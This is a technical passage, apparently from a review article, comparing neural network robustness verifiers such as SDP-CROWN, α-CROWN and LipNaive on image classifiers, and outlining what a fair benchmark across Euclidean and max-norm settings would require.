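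The number of images SDP-CROWN certified was 60% to 96% of the attack limit on the nine networks with small constants, but only 14% to 46% on these five. It still certified more images than α-CROWN on all five, but fewer than BICCOS on CNN-A-Adv. LipNaive, which ranked second on the nine networks, certified no images on these five.

CNN-A and CNN-A-Adv have the same layers, so their architecture can't explain the difference. But their weights differ greatly in how far they can stretch a vector, with a product of spectral norms of 0.99 for CNN-A and 632 for CNN-A-Adv. At the radii in the tables, LipNaive's bound on the distance the scores can move is 0.09 for CNN-A and 79 for CNN-A-Adv, where it is useless.

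SDP-CROWN suffers from the same growth, and its balls can also fit the regions poorly. A weight matrix turns a ball into a tilted ellipsoid, longer in some directions than in others. For example, the matrix with rows (0.5, 0.5) and (1.5, −0.5) turns a disc of radius 1 into an ellipse that extends 1.62 from its centre in the longest direction and 0.62 in the shortest. The smallest disc around this ellipse has radius 1.62, so it is 2.6 times too wide in the narrow direction. SDP-CROWN can also use an ellipsoid instead of a ball, but the ellipsoid's axes must line up with the neurons, so it fits a tilted shape badly. On the nine networks, however, training for small spectral norms kept the balls nearly tight.

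The affine-image method avoids the enclosing shape by keeping the equation z = Wx + b, with x in the original ball, as a constraint. This describes the inputs of the first layer's neurons exactly. A matrix with one row per pixel value must then be positive semidefinite, and checking this exactly would be as slow as solving a full SDP. The method instead uses a stricter test that is quick to compute. After a rescaling that the program optimises, each diagonal entry must be at least as large as the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. In a convolutional layer most of the entries are zero, because two pixels interact only if some filter window covers both. In the experiments, the program applied this constraint only to the first layer of the five unconstrained networks.

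In the max-norm tests of Wang and colleagues, α-CROWN certified most of the images that survived the attack on CNN-A-Adv and CNN-A-Adv-4. In the Euclidean tests, a larger share of images survived the attack, but α-CROWN certified only 0.5% on each network. Changing the norm alone moved α-CROWN from among the best fast verifiers on these two networks to among the worst. The change hardly affected the LP on the small normally trained MNIST network, perhaps because the √n factor has less effect in layers of 100 neurons than in convolutional layers with thousands.

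### What a joint benchmark would need

Methods built for Euclidean balls likewise lose precision on max-norm boxes. Entesari and Fazlyab's bound for a box multiplies a Euclidean Lipschitz constant by the distance from the box's center to its corners, ε√n. For the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image and ε = 8/255, that distance is 1.74, more than 18 times the Euclidean radius of 24/255 at which LipNaive did well. Other regions also need their own bounds. For example, *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (2025) develops bound propagation for attackers who can change only a limited number of pixels.

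A benchmark would have to vary the norm and the training method independently to settle the ranking. Researchers would train each architecture normally, with PGD, with max-norm certified training, and for a small Lipschitz constant. They would then run every verifier on the same weights and images under both norms, at radii where the attack succeeds equally often. Lipschitz verifiers would need constants computed for the norm in use, and all verifiers would need the same hardware and time limit. Someone other than the verifiers' developers should choose the networks, including residual networks, which neither SDP-CROWN study tested.

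The benchmark would also need inputs with known counterexamples, since even a short Lipschitz calculation can contain errors. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks* (2025) reports subtle bugs in the certification code of an earlier Lipschitz method.
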